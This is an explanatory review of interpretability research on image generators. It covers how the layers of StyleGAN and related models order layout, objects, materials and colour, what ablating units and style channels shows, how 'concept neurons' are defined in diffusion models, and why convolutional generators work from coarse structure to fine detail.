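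Yang and colleagues explain that a classifier gives different bedrooms different scores for a concept even if the generator can't vary it. An SVM can then learn whatever separates the high scores from the low ones. Probes have much the same problem with correlated features. Counting how often the classifier detects each attribute doesn't identify what the generator can vary either, since the most frequent attributes were "no horizon", "man-made" and "enclosed area", which are true of bedrooms in general. With re-scoring, attributes that the generator could change, such as wood and indoor lighting, ranked higher.

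Re-scoring can also show which concepts change together. Changing a bedroom's layout barely moved the scores for its attributes. In another test, increasing the indoor lighting also changed the natural lighting. Concepts at different levels were thus easier to separate than two kinds of lighting at the same level.

#### BigGAN and the limits of the method

The researchers repeated part of the test on BigGAN, another design that receives the code at every layer. BigGAN also takes a label for the type of scene, so they did not test objects, and they divided its 12 layers into only two halves. Shifting the code at the last six layers changed attributes better than shifting it at the first six or all 12. This supports the claim that attributes come late, but it doesn't show whether layout comes before objects. The layer test can't be used on a progressive GAN, because its code enters only at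 the start.

Yang and colleagues give three limits of their own:

- **Layout covers only indoor rooms.** They measured it by whether the line where two walls meet lies left or right of the picture's centre. A church seen from outside has no such line, so they couldn't change its layout with this method.
- **The classifiers make mistakes.** For some attributes they were inaccurate enough to produce poor boundaries.
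- **The boundaries are linear.** If a concept follows a curved path through the codes, a single straight direction may miss much of it.

### Learning separate directions at each layer

The scene study began with a list of concepts and searched for each one in a finished generator. EigenGAN, the face generator built by He and colleagues, learns six directions at each of its six layers during training, without any labels. The researchers then vary one direction at a time and see what changes. At layer i, the generator adds the following to the layer's activations, after a simple transformation:

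φᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ lᵢⱼ uᵢⱼ + μᵢ

Each uᵢⱼ is a learned direction, at right angles to the others in its layer. The random number zᵢⱼ sets how far to move along it, lᵢⱼ is its learned importance, and μᵢ is a learned starting point. Each direction is a pattern across all the layer's units and grid locations, whereas a StyleGAN style scales each unit by the same amount at every location. If both designs show the same order, the order probably doesn't depend on StyleGAN's scaling.

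The order was similar. Layer 6, the last, had a direction that changed the hue of the picture, and layer 5 had one that changed hair colour. Layer 4 had directions for face shape, pose and smiling, and layer 3 had one for the side of the body. The first two layers were harder to interpret. One direction in layer 1 added facial hair at one end and a hat at the other, and one in layer 2 changed both the side of the hair and the texture of the background.

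He and colleagues also used a classifier to measure how much of the information about a labelled attribute each direction contained. The gender direction contained 57 per cent of the information about gender. The equivalent figures were 55 per cent for smiling, 38 per cent for black hair and 33 per cent for glasses. The gender direction also contained 14 per cent of the information about glasses and 12 per cent of the information about smiling, so it didn't control gender alone.

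When the researchers removed the layered directions and added the random numbers directly to the activations, those numbers controlled only minor variations, and the noise at the start of the network determined most of the picture.

However, the results varied between training runs. Gender and pose sometimes had separate directions and sometimes shared one in an earlier layer. Some runs produced no direction for glasses, perhaps because glasses are uncommon in the training pictures. Pose appears in EigenGAN's fourth layer, which works on a 32-pixel grid, while in StyleGAN it followed the styles of the 4- and 8-pixel grids. The general order therefore seems more reliable than any claim that pose belongs to a particular layer or scale.

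### Materials and lighting

Many properties of faces and rooms vary together, so it is hard to test one at a time. Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2023), in *Unsupervised learning reveals interpretable latent representations for translucency perception*, trained an 18-layer StyleGAN2 on 8,085 photographs of soap. They gradually replaced one soap's code with another's at one group of layers and asked people which attribute changed most.

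People chose shape or orientation about 97 per cent of the time for layers 1 to 6, and colour about 73 per cent of the time for layers 10 to 18. For layers 7 to 9, they chose material about 75 per cent of the time when one soap was opaque and the other translucent, but only about 35 per cent when the materials were similar. The middle layers can therefore appear to control different things depending on which two pictures researchers mix.

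A second test supports the link between these layers and material. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer's codes to tell milky soaps from clear glycerin ones. The classifiers for layers 7 to 9 agreed best with people's ratings of translucency. Shifting the code at layer 9 made a soap more or less translucent without changing its shape, while shifting it at layer 12 had little effect on the material.

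Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026), in *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, had better control over the training pictures. They produced 10,080 images of painted-looking objects from every combination of 20 shapes, four illuminations, seven levels of gloss, six colours and three painting styles. They then trained a 16-layer StyleGAN2 on the images without these labels. For each layer, they calculated how much information its code X contained about one property Y once the other properties Z were known:

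Corr_MI(X; Y | Z) = I(X; Y | Z) − E[ I(X; Y_perm | Z) ]

The second term is the average score after shuffling the labels of Y, so it removes information that appears only by chance. Shape and illumination scored highest in layers 0 to 5, gloss in layer 6, painting style in layer 8, and colour in layers 9 to 15. The codes came from an encoder trained after the generator, so the scores may partly show where the encoder places information. But changing the codes at early, middle and late layers affected these properties in the same order, so this is less of a concern.

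The four StyleGAN studies can be compared by grid size, if each pair of layers shares a grid as in the original design:

| Study | Pictures | Pose, layout or shape | Objects, parts or materials | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karras and colleagues | Faces | 4–8 pixels | 16–32 pixels | 64–1,024 pixels |
| Yang and colleagues | Rooms | 4 pixels | 8–16 pixels (objects), 32–128 (attributes) | 256 pixels |
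| Liao and colleagues | Soap | 4–16 pixels | 32–64 pixels | 64–1,024 pixels |
| Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues | Painted objects | 4–16 pixels | 32 pixels (gloss), 64 (painting style) | 64–512 pixels |

Colour comes last in all four, starting at 256 pixels in the rooms and at 64 in the other three. The layers that affect materials are fairly consistent. Gloss and translucency fall on the 32- and 64-pixel grids, and Yang and colleagues turned cloth furniture into wood in their upper layers.

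The layers that control lighting vary. They are the ones that also control shape in the painted objects, attributes in the rooms, and colours in the faces. This is probably because "lighting" covers several kinds of variation, some closer to layout and others closer to colour. In the soap study, layers 4 to 6 changed the direction of the light, which moves the shadows, while layers 7 to 9 changed the strength of the light from behind.

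## Can single neurons be shown to cause objects, shapes or colours?

To find out what a unit does, researchers have to change only that unit or a small set of units. Changing a style can't show this because it alters every unit in a layer. In StyleGAN2, one unit is often enough to control one attribute of a face, such as a smile or lip colour. Objects in a progressive GAN usually depend on a set of units. The evidence from diffusion models is weaker, partly because several papers about them use "neuron" for a single weight, which is much smaller than a unit.

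### Switching units off and on

Dissection only finds correlations, so Bau and colleagues followed it with ablation and insertion. For insertion, they set each unit to a constant k, which is the unit's average activation at places where the object appears. The average causal effect (ACE) of a set of units U on a class c is the difference between the results of the two interventions:

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(xᵢ)] − E[s_c(xₐ)]

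Here xᵢ is the picture after insertion, xₐ is the picture after ablation, and s_c is the segmenter's mask for the class. E is the average over pictures and locations. The researchers divide the masks by how common the class normally is, to compare rare classes with common ones.

For example, suppose that trees normally cover 10 per cent of a generator's pictures. The segmenter finds trees at 40 per cent of the tested locations after insertion and at 4 per cent after ablation. The difference is 0.36, and dividing by 0.10 gives an ACE of 3.6. If ablation had removed no trees, the ACE would still be 3.0, so a high ACE doesn't prove that these units are necessary for drawing trees.

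A layer with 512 units has more than 10³⁵ possible sets of 20, far too many to test. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a number αᵤ between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it, and searched for the best numbers:

1. Start each αᵤ at the unit's IoU for the class, divided by the highest IoU in the layer.
2. Ablate each unit partially, by multiplying its activation by 1 − αᵤ, and insert it partially, by mixing αᵤ parts of k with 1 − αᵤ parts of the original activation.
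3. Adjust all the numbers by gradient descent to reduce −δ + λ‖α‖₂. The first term rewards a large causal effect, and the second penalises interventions that are larger than necessary.
4. Keep the 20 units with the largest αᵤ.

#### Removing objects

In a generator trained on conference rooms, ablating 20 of 512 units removed most of the people from 1,000 random pictures. Other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. But the sets for tables and chairs made those objects smaller and sparser, and rarely eliminated them.

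The result also depended on the type of room. Windows were about as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned which objects a scene must have, since nearly all conference rooms have chairs and nearly all bedrooms have a window. A simpler possibility is that more than 20 units contribute to these objects. In their dining-room generator, 31 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables, so ablating 20 would have left 11 working.

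The follow-up study supports the idea that objects are spread over many units. Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 units in layer 4 of a church generator that best matched trees. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3 per cent over 10,000 pictures. That is a large effect for 4 per cent of the layer, but almost half of the tree pixels remained. Walls and windows appeared where trees had been, so the generator had apparently computed parts of the building that the trees hid.

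#### Doors in the sky

To insert a door, the researchers forced 20 door units on at a single position in layer 4 of the same generator. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size, orientation and material suited the building. It worked especially well where there was already a window. The same intervention produced almost nothing in the sky or on a tree.

Bau and colleagues traced the change to the door units through the later layers to see where it was lost. The change grew through the layers, peaking at layer 12, and it grew more near buildings than near sky or trees. So the door units cause doors, but only together with other activations in the same place. The researchers did not establish how the later layers suppress a door in the sky.

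#### Units that cause flaws

Some units cause visible flaws instead of objects. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most activated each unit in layer 4 and picked out 20 units whose pictures had obvious artefacts, which took about ten minutes. Ablating those units lowered the FID, a measure of distance from real photographs, from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred 72.4 per cent of the repaired pictures to the originals, compared with 49.9 per cent of those with random units ablated.

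The comparison with random units makes this good evidence that the chosen units cause the flaws. The size of the improvement is less informative, because the researchers measured it on 10,000 pictures chosen for high activation of the same 20 units. Typical pictures have fewer of these flaws, so their FID would probably improve less.

Nearly all of these interventions were at layer 4, one of the layers with the most object units, so they don't test whether late units cause edges or colours. StyleGAN2 is more useful for that question because researchers can adjust its units one at a time in every layer.

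### One style channel at a time

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) studied StyleGAN2's style channels. A style channel is a single number that scales one unit over the whole picture. Their 1,024 by 1,024 pixel face generator has 9,088 style channels. Of these, 6,048 scale units in the main layers. The other 3,040 belong to the colour-output layers, which convert the feature maps at each grid size into red, green and blue values.

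They first compared three codes for the same pictures: the random code Z, the code W that StyleGAN2 computes from it, and the full set of style channels, S. They generated 500,000 faces and used classifiers to score 31 attributes, such as grey hair or smiling. For each attribute they kept the highest and lowest 2 per cent, trained models to predict the attribute from each code on half of these examples, and tested the models on the other half. This gave three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

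| Code | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Disentanglement measures the extent to which each number in the code captures at most one attribute. Completeness measures the extent to which a single number captures each attribute. Informativeness measures how accurately the attributes can be predicted from the code.

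W and S are almost equally informative, which is unsurprising because the generator computes S from W with a simple linear formula. But an attribute spread over many numbers in W tends to depend on only a few in S. These scores have the same weakness as probes, since a channel could score well on an attribute it doesn't control. The next two experiments tested what each channel changes.

#### Channels that act on one region

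A gradient map shows how much each part of a picture would change if one style channel changed slightly. Wu and colleagues computed a map of 32 by 32 cells for every channel and compared it with a segmenter's regions, such as hair or mouth. The overlap between channel u and region c is

OC(u, c) = |(Gᵤ > t) ∩ M_c| / |M_c|²

where Gᵤ is the gradient map and M_c is the mask of the region. The threshold t is whatever value makes the two masks the same size. Squaring the bottom of the fraction favours small regions, where a good overlap is harder to get by accident. If half of the channel's mask falls inside a region of 40 cells, the score is 20/1,600, or 0.0125. The same proportion for a region of 400 cells gives 200/160,000, or 0.00125.

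The researchers did this for 1,000 pictures. They counted a channel as local if the same region had the highest overlap in most of the pictures and the second most frequent region did so no more than half as often.

| Generator | Local channels | Main-layer channels | Share | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,871 | 6,048 | 30.9% | Clothes, hair |
| Cars | 913 | 5,952 | 15.3% | Windows, wheels |
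| Bedrooms | 421 | 5,376 | 7.8% | Bed |

Almost all of the local channels are in the middle layers, with very few near the input or the output. This agrees with dissection, which found most object units in the middle of a progressive GAN. But the test only detects channels that act on one region, so a channel that turns the head or tints the whole picture would fail it, however large its effect. The scarcity of local channels in early and late layers is therefore what style mixing would predict, and doesn't mean that the channels there have little effect.

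The shares for the three generators are hard to compare because Wu and colleagues used one segmenter for faces and another for bedrooms and cars, and a different list of regions could change the count. A channel that acts on only one region also doesn't always have a meaningful effect. The researchers judged 19 of the 20 most localised channels for eyebrows to be meaningful, but only six of the 20 for eyes.

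#### The channels for glasses, smiles and hair colour

To find channels for an attribute, Wu and colleagues took examples that had it, such as faces with grey hair, and looked for channels whose values consistently differed from the average. They measured each difference in standard deviations, then divided the mean difference by the spread of the differences. If a channel's value in the grey-haired faces averages 2 standard deviations above the overall mean, with a spread of 0.5, it scores 4. With a spread of 4, it would score only 0.5.

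They then changed the 30 highest-ranked channels for each attribute, one by one, and looked at the pictures. Of 26 attributes, 16 had at least one channel that controlled them without much side effect. In 14 of those 16, the channel with the top rank was one of them. Translating the paper's layer numbers into grid sizes gives this order:

| Attribute | Number of channels | Grid size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
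| Glasses | 4 | 8 |
| Bangs | 8 | 8 (one), 16 (six), 32 (one) |
| Receding hairline | 4 | 16 |
| Wavy hair | 5 | 16 (four), 32 (one) |
| Smiling | 1 | 16 |
| Hat size | 1 | 16 |
| Suit or tie | 4 | 16 (one), 32 (two), 64 (one) |
| Gender, goatee, double chin, earrings | 1 each | 32 |
| Sideburns | 1 | 64 |
| Black, blond and grey hair | 3 in total | 64 |
| Lipstick | 1 | 128 |

Hair is the most useful case because shape and colour can be compared in the same object. Fourteen channels control bangs, waves and receding hairlines, and some control two of these. Eleven are on the 16-pixel grid, two on the 32-pixel grid and one on the 8-pixel grid. All the channels for hair colour are on the 64-pixel grid. So the generator sets the shape of the hair a few layers before its colour, using separate channels for each.

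Colour control also starts well before the end of the network. The face generator has three more grid sizes, up to 1,024 pixels, after the one where units control lipstick. Units in the later middle layers can evidently colour one part of a face without changing the rest.

Attributes that mix shape and colour fit the order less neatly. Channels for suits are spread over three grid sizes, and the channel for sideburns is on the same grid as hair colour, although sideburns also depend on where hair grows.

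Ten attributes had no clean single channel, including "young", "chubby", "high cheekbones" and "brown hair". Wu and colleagues explain that most of these are correlated with other attributes in the training pictures, as high cheekbones are with smiling. Youth involves several visible changes at once, and there were separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair. The top channel for black hair is also the top channel for blond hair, so brown hair may lack its own channel simply because it is a value in between.

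The method also missed the channels for arched and bushy eyebrows. The search for local channels found one for each, on the 32-pixel and 64-pixel grids.

Wu and colleagues judged by eye whether a control changed only its intended attribute, but for gender, grey hair and lipstick they also measured the side effects. They changed each of these by a fixed amount, as measured by a classifier, and recorded the average change in the scores for other attributes. Changing single style channels caused smaller side effects than two earlier methods, which change many channels together.

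#### A second search in the same generator

Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023), in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, searched StyleGAN2's style channels using a different method from Wu and colleagues. They ran a classifier on each generated face and calculated how strongly the classifier's score would respond to a small change in each channel. For lipstick, smiling, goatee and gender, the top channel was the one Wu and colleagues had found, so those channels are unlikely to be a product of one search method. But both studies used a StyleGAN2 trained on the same collection of faces, so the agreement doesn't show that another training run would produce a channel for smiling.

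The second study also measured how selectively each control changed its target attribute, by dividing the change in that attribute by the average change in the others. For the earlier method, the ratio was 8.03 for black hair, 5.49 for goatees, 2.46 for smiling, 1.89 for gender and 0.53 for glasses. Changing the "glasses" channel affected other attributes more, on average, than it affected glasses. With the channels that Yan and colleagues chose, the ratio for glasses was 7.31.

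These ratios need some caution. Both papers list the same channel first for gender, yet the ratio is 1.89 for the earlier method and 4.54 for the later one. Something other than the choice of channel, perhaps the size of the change, must affect the result. For glasses, the two top channels are numbers 288 and 228 of the same layer, so one number could be a misprint.

A single channel also rarely accounts for everything that happens in a region. When Yan and colleagues added up the mouth region's responses to all 9,088 channels, the top 200, about 2 per cent of them, made up 40.6 per cent of the total. They also found that single channels were too weak to completely change complex attributes such as age, and that changing several at once sometimes gave unreliable results.

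#### Channels that change only colour

None of the 3,040 channels in the colour-output layers acted on only one region. When Wu and colleagues added random noise to these channels, the colours changed, but the shapes and the specific attributes of the face or car stayed the same.

Noise in the colour-output layers with grids of 4 to 16 pixels mostly affected the centre of the face or car. From 32 to 128 pixels it usually affected the whole object, and from 256 pixels upwards the effect was much stronger and covered the whole picture. Even the earliest colour-output layers can therefore change colours, so the rule that colour comes late describes the main layers better than the generator as a whole.

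Yan and colleagues similarly found that no channel after the 128-pixel layer, which contains the lipstick channel, could change the shape of anything, and that slight changes to these later channels shifted the colour of the whole picture. This is the causal evidence that dissection of the progressive GAN lacked, at least for colour. Neither study of StyleGAN2 tested edges.

### Concept neurons in diffusion models

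Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, uses cross-attention to bring the prompt into the picture. For each location in the picture, a cross-attention layer compares a query with a key for every word in the prompt, then adds in a mixture of the words' values. Learned weights produce the queries, keys and values. In much of the research on "concept neurons", the "neurons" are individual weights in these and similar attention layers. A unit depends on many such weights, so a concept neuron in this sense isn't comparable to a unit for smiling in StyleGAN2.

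Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, searched the key and value weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for neurons that correspond to one particular subject, such as a certain cat. They start with a few photographs of the cat and a made-up word for it. A loss L measures how badly the model draws this cat when the prompt contains that word, with a second term that preserves the model's knowledge of other cats. A weight θ counts as a concept neuron if moving it towards zero lowers the loss, which is true for small changes when

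θ · ∂L/∂θ > 0

For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 gives a product of 0.1. The positive gradient means that increasing the weight would increase the loss, so moving it towards zero reduces the loss. A weight of −0.5 with the same gradient gives a product of −0.1, and moving it towards zero increases the loss because the weight goes up. Liu and colleagues repeat this calculation at several values of each weight and keep the weights whose total exceeds a threshold.

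They then set all of those weights to zero. The cat's outline appeared in the attention map for the made-up word, and the cat appeared in the finished picture. Producing a single subject required zeroing about 1.32 per cent of the weights in the attention layers. Zeroing the weights for a cat and those for a wooden pot together produced a picture with both.

Zeroing the concept neurons has nearly the opposite effect to ablating units in a GAN. Ablating tree units removes trees, which suggests that those units help to draw them. Zeroing the concept neurons makes the cat appear, so these weights can't have drawn the cat. The method seems more like a crude form of fine-tuning in which weights can only be set to zero. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the same weights with ordinary precision and got similar pictures, which fits this interpretation. The experiment shows that a small change to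 the model is enough to add a subject, but it doesn't show where the model encodes cats.

Liu and colleagues also argue that different subjects have separate neurons. In one layer, the sets for the cat and the pot shared only 2.42 per cent of their neurons, but two random sets would probably share even less. If each contained a random 1.32 per cent of the weights, they would have about 0.7 per cent in common. This comparison is rough because 1.32 per cent is an average, and the share in this layer may differ.

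#### Later searches for concept neurons

Other researchers have put the idea to practical use. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for neurons responsible for training pictures that a diffusion model had memorised. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes only the neurons most closely related to a new concept, so that the model loses less of what it learned before.

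In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) try to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They also define a concept neuron as one cross-attention weight, but choose the weights differently. They generate a picture of the concept and use CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to score how well it matches the prompt. A weight counts as a concept neuron if the gradient of the score with respect to that weight is more than two standard deviations above the average. This rule would select some weights for almost any concept, so finding concept neurons this way is not evidence that the model stores the concept in a particular place.

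Mansi and colleagues also found that the set of concept neurons changed after every step of fine-tuning, so a list that is correct for the original model can become outdated as soon as researchers start to edit that model.

Neurons for different concepts can also overlap heavily. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) identifies the neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that respond to each of 40 concepts and compares the sets using Jaccard similarity, which is IoU applied to lists of neurons. The sets for different kinds of building were fairly similar, but some pairs of concepts from different categories also had a similarity as high as 0.71. Two sets of 100 neurons would need to share about 83 to reach that figure. The paper concludes that removing such neurons could damage more than one concept, and recommends fine-tuning them instead.

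This makes it harder to conclude that Stable Diffusion generally uses separate neurons for separate concepts. It doesn't directly contradict the small overlap in *Cones*, because the two studies select different kinds of neuron by different methods.

### From single neurons to sparse features

These results help explain why many researchers now study sparse features instead of single neurons. An object often depends on many units, so changing a few leaves much of it in place, as with the trees. One neuron can also serve several concepts, so removing it to change one can affect the others. Sparse features are meant to address both problems, because each one is a direction across many units.

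*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that combinations of neurons matter. The experiment tested how changing the key and value weights in cross-attention affected pictures of a cat. Each neuron here is a list of weights, which has a direction and a length. Rotating all the neurons in a layer together by a small amount changed what the model drew for "cat", while rotating each neuron independently made the whole picture much worse. The paper concludes that concepts depend more on the neurons' directions than on their lengths, and that image quality depends on the angles between neurons. The experiment was small and covered only one concept, but if the result holds more generally, scaling a single neuron up or down would be a poor way to find out what a diffusion model encodes.

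StyleGAN2 may be well suited to testing what single units cause because its style channels scale each unit separately, during training as well as afterwards. Wu and colleagues give a similar reason for the advantage of style channels over the code W, where changing one number affects the styles of an entire layer. Stable Diffusion's cross-attention has no such per-unit control.

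## Why do convolutional generators go from large structure to fine detail, and does depth guarantee it?

A convolutional generator builds large structure first mainly because its early layers work on very small grids. These grids are too coarse to hold fine detail, and each cell can affect a wide area of the picture. Depth alone doesn't guarantee this order. If researchers stack several latent codes without giving each one a different route to the pixels, a single code can end up encoding almost all the variation.

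### How far one cell can reach

In a classifier, the receptive field of a neuron is the patch of the picture that can affect it. *Generative Fields*, by He and colleagues, defines the generative field of a cell in a generator's feature map as the patch of the finished picture that the cell can affect. In a StyleGAN2 that makes pictures 256 pixels wide, the paper calculates that this field is 251 pixels wide for a cell on the 8 by 8 grid, 59 pixels on the 32 by 32 grid, and 11 pixels on the 128 by 128 grid.

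These sizes follow a simple rule. Going back from the output, each halving of the grid doubles the field and adds 5:

| Grid width | Calculation | Field in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | Starting value | 3 |
| 128 | 2 × 3 + 5 | 11 |
| 64 | 2 × 11 + 5 | 27 |
| 32 | 2 × 27 + 5 | 59 |
| 16 | 2 × 59 + 5 | 123 |
| 8 | 2 × 123 + 5 | 251 |

(For the 4 by 4 grid the rule gives 507, and He and colleagues list 506.)

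The formula 8s − 5 gives the same numbers, where s is the width in pixels that one cell covers. A cell on any grid can therefore affect an area about eight cells wide. This area is nearly the whole picture on the 8 by 8 grid and smaller than an eye on the 128 by 128 grid.

A field marks how far a cell's influence can reach but doesn't measure how strong that influence is. Suppose two convolutions in a row each spread a value equally over three neighbouring positions. The value then reaches five positions in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, because more routes lead to the middle than to the edges. After a dozen layers, most of a cell's influence may fall well inside its field. The field sizes are also approximate, because the formula uses only the width and stride of each convolution and leaves out the smoothing that StyleGAN2 applies when it enlarges a grid.

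In the original StyleGAN, a value can affect the picture even outside its field, because the normalisation lets one extreme value shrink all the others in its feature map. Karras and colleagues think this explains the blob-like flaws, since a strong spike in one place would let the generator set the strength of the signal everywhere else. The flaws disappear without the normalisation. The rare pictures without a blob, perhaps one in a thousand, were severely corrupted. This is decent evidence that a small spot was affecting the whole picture.

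#### Why early grids can't hold fine detail

The other reason is that a coarse grid can't represent fine detail. A pattern's frequency is the number of times it repeats across the picture. A grid can represent at most half as many repeats as it has cells across, so an 8 by 8 grid can hold four light stripes and four dark ones, but not a hundred strands of hair.

*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* uses this limit to describe what each operation in a generator does:

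1. Upsampling enlarges the grid. Ideally it leaves the pattern unchanged and only makes room for higher frequencies.
2. Convolution mixes neighbouring values and the different feature maps, but adds no new frequencies.
3. The nonlinearity, such as setting negative values to zero, creates new frequencies. It can turn a smooth wave into one with sharp corners, for example.

Fine detail can therefore take its final form only after enough rounds of upsampling, but early layers can still influence it. Each cell on the 8 by 8 grid has 512 channels, and some of them could indicate that hair in this area should be curly. Later layers would then draw the curls.

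### Small patterns can cover the whole picture

A single cell in a late layer affects only a few pixels, but researchers usually change a style channel, which acts at every location at once. Changing a late layer can therefore alter the colour scheme of an entire room. For example, if a late unit is active everywhere and adds a little blue, doubling its style channel makes the whole picture bluer.

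The generative field limits the size of the pattern that one cell can draw, but a style channel can still affect the whole image because it repeats the change over the whole grid. A late channel can also colour only the lips, because earlier layers have already determined where the lips are and the channel's feature map can be active only there.

He and colleagues tested their theory with a system that copies the pose and expression from one face to another by adjusting StyleGAN2's style channels. They allowed adjustments only in certain layers and averaged the results over 100 pairs of faces. The faces were about 142 pixels wide, so if the theory is right, layers with fields much smaller than that shouldn't be able to turn the head.

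| Layers adjusted | Fields in pixels | Pose error | Expression error | Similarity to the original person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 251 to 506 | 0.67 | 0.028 | 0.76 |
| 3 to 6 | 59 to 187 | 1.21 | 0.017 | 0.73 |
| 6 to 11 | 7 to 59 | 0.84 | 0.033 | 0.69 |

The first two rows fit the theory. The layers with the largest fields copied pose best, and the middle layers copied expression best. The last row doesn't fit, because layers with small fields copied pose better than the middle layers did. He and colleagues explain that these layers tore and stretched the face until the pose detector gave it a good score. Their example pictures show torn faces, and the low similarity score supports this explanation. But if a broken face can get a good pose score, the other pose scores are less convincing. The test also changed styles, which act everywhere, so it doesn't directly test how far one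 cell's influence spreads.

StyleGAN's noise inputs are closer to a change in a single cell, because they add a separate number at each location. They usually affect only details, but *One Model to Reconstruct Them All* (2020) reports that noise can also control the content of a picture and the colours of individual pixels. When Karras and colleagues searched for the code and noise that would reproduce a given photograph, they penalised noise with any regular pattern so that it could not carry part of the picture. Noise therefore usually affects only details partly because it is random, and the layers themselves allow other uses.

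### How much each grid size contributes during training

StyleGAN2 enlarges the pictures from its colour-output layers and adds them up, so researchers can measure how much each grid size contributes to the pixels. Karras and colleagues generated 1,024 random pictures at various points in training, calculated the standard deviation of the pixel values from each colour-output layer, and scaled the results to add up to 100 per cent.

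Early in StyleGAN2's training, the low-resolution layers contributed most, and the balance gradually shifted towards higher resolutions. The design didn't force this coarse-to-fine order, because StyleGAN2 has all its layers from the start. Progressive GANs were trained by progressive growing, which did impose it.

Karras and colleagues expected the 1,024-pixel layers to dominate by the end of training, but they didn't. The pictures looked like sharpened 512-pixel pictures and lacked some of the finest detail in the training photographs. The researchers suspected that the last layers were too small, so they doubled the number of feature maps in the layers from 64 to 1,024 pixels, which increased the generator from 25 million to 30 million parameters. The highest resolution then contributed much more, and the FID improved from 3.31 to 2.84.

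So a layer's position determines what it could add, but not how much it adds. A large standard deviation, though, shows only that a layer changes the pixels a lot, not that it draws anything in particular. An early layer can also have a large effect through the feature maps it passes on, which this measurement counts as the effect of later layers.

### Details that stick to the pixels

*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* found that StyleGAN2's coarse features mostly control whether fine details are present, while much of the detail stays at fixed pixel coordinates. As a face moves across the picture, the hairs tend to stay where they were. When a real head turns, the nose and its pores move with it. For a generator to work the same way, its early layers would have to determine where the head is, and every later detail would have to take its position from them.

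One test averaged many pictures of an animal made from nearly identical codes. The animal's position varied slightly between pictures, so the average should have been evenly blurred. With StyleGAN2, parts of the fur stayed sharp because the hairs were at the same pixels in every picture.

Later layers must therefore have had some way of telling where they were on the grid. The paper identifies several:

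- **Image borders.** Convolutions treat the edge of the grid differently from the middle, which reveals the distance to the edge.
- **Noise inputs.** Each one belongs to a fixed location.
- **Aliasing.** If upsampling simply copies each value of a 4 by 4 grid into four cells, the old grid remains visible in the new one, and the network can tell odd cells from even ones. Over several scales, these clues add up to exact coordinates. Smoother upsampling makes them fainter, but a network can learn to amplify them.

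The researchers redesigned the generator to remove these clues. They tested it by shifting its input and checking whether the picture shifted by the same amount. A StyleGAN2 with a shiftable input scored 16.2 decibels, meaning a typical error of about 15 per cent of the full range of pixel values. The new design, StyleGAN3, scored 63.0 decibels, or about 0.07 per cent. Some of StyleGAN3's feature maps also appeared to contain a coordinate system that moved with the face, which would let later layers attach details to its surface.

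This is strong evidence against a clean hierarchy in StyleGAN2. Early layers control the layout of large things, but the exact position of a hair depends partly on the pixel grid. Realistic still pictures don't require a clean hierarchy, since StyleGAN2's FID in the same comparison was 4.79, close to StyleGAN3's 4.62. Even after the redesign, teeth still moved incorrectly when the head turned. The researchers suspect that the discriminator, which they had not redesigned, gives higher scores to images with front teeth at certain pixels.

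Progressive growing had caused a similar problem. In generators trained that way, teeth and eyes would stay in place and then jump to a new position. Karras and colleagues believe this happened because each grid size had temporarily been the output size and had to produce as much fine detail as it could, which left too much of that detail in the trained network's middle layers. The same sequence of grids can therefore give a cleaner or a messier hierarchy, depending on how the network is trained.

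### What generators do before training

Untrained generators help separate the effect of architecture from the effect of learning. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) gave a generator random weights and a fixed random input, then adjusted the weights to reproduce one damaged photograph, with no other training images. The network reproduced the scene before it reproduced the damage, so stopping at the right time gave a cleaner version of the photograph. They concluded that a generator's structure captures many low-level statistics of images before any learning.

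The explanation seems to be a bias towards low frequencies. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found that the network fits low frequencies first, so stopping early works like a smoothing filter. *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (2021) found that several deep image prior networks learned low frequencies both faster and better than high ones. These results show that the architecture itself favours coarse structure, but they concern the order in which frequencies are learned during fitting, not the order of layers.

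#### Upsampling matters more than depth

A network can have this preference without trainable filters that span several cells. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) discusses a generator that has no such filters but still fits a natural picture much faster than it fits noise.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Upsampling*, looked for the part responsible. They replaced the 3 by 3 filters in a six-layer generator with filters that act on one cell at a time, and it could still remove noise from a photograph. Removing the upsampling made it much worse at this, and using fewer layers didn't make up for the loss.

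The type of upsampling also mattered. Any upsampling by a factor of two is equivalent to inserting zeros between the old values and then filling the gaps with a filter. The zeros create a false copy of the pattern at high frequencies, which a smoothing filter suppresses. When Liu and colleagues tested several fixed filters on detailed photographs, the output was closest to the clean photograph after 2,424 of 5,000 steps with simple copying and after 4,957 with the strongest smoothing. A learned filter, called a transposed convolution, may not smooth at all, and it reproduced noise sooner than a standard fixed filter.

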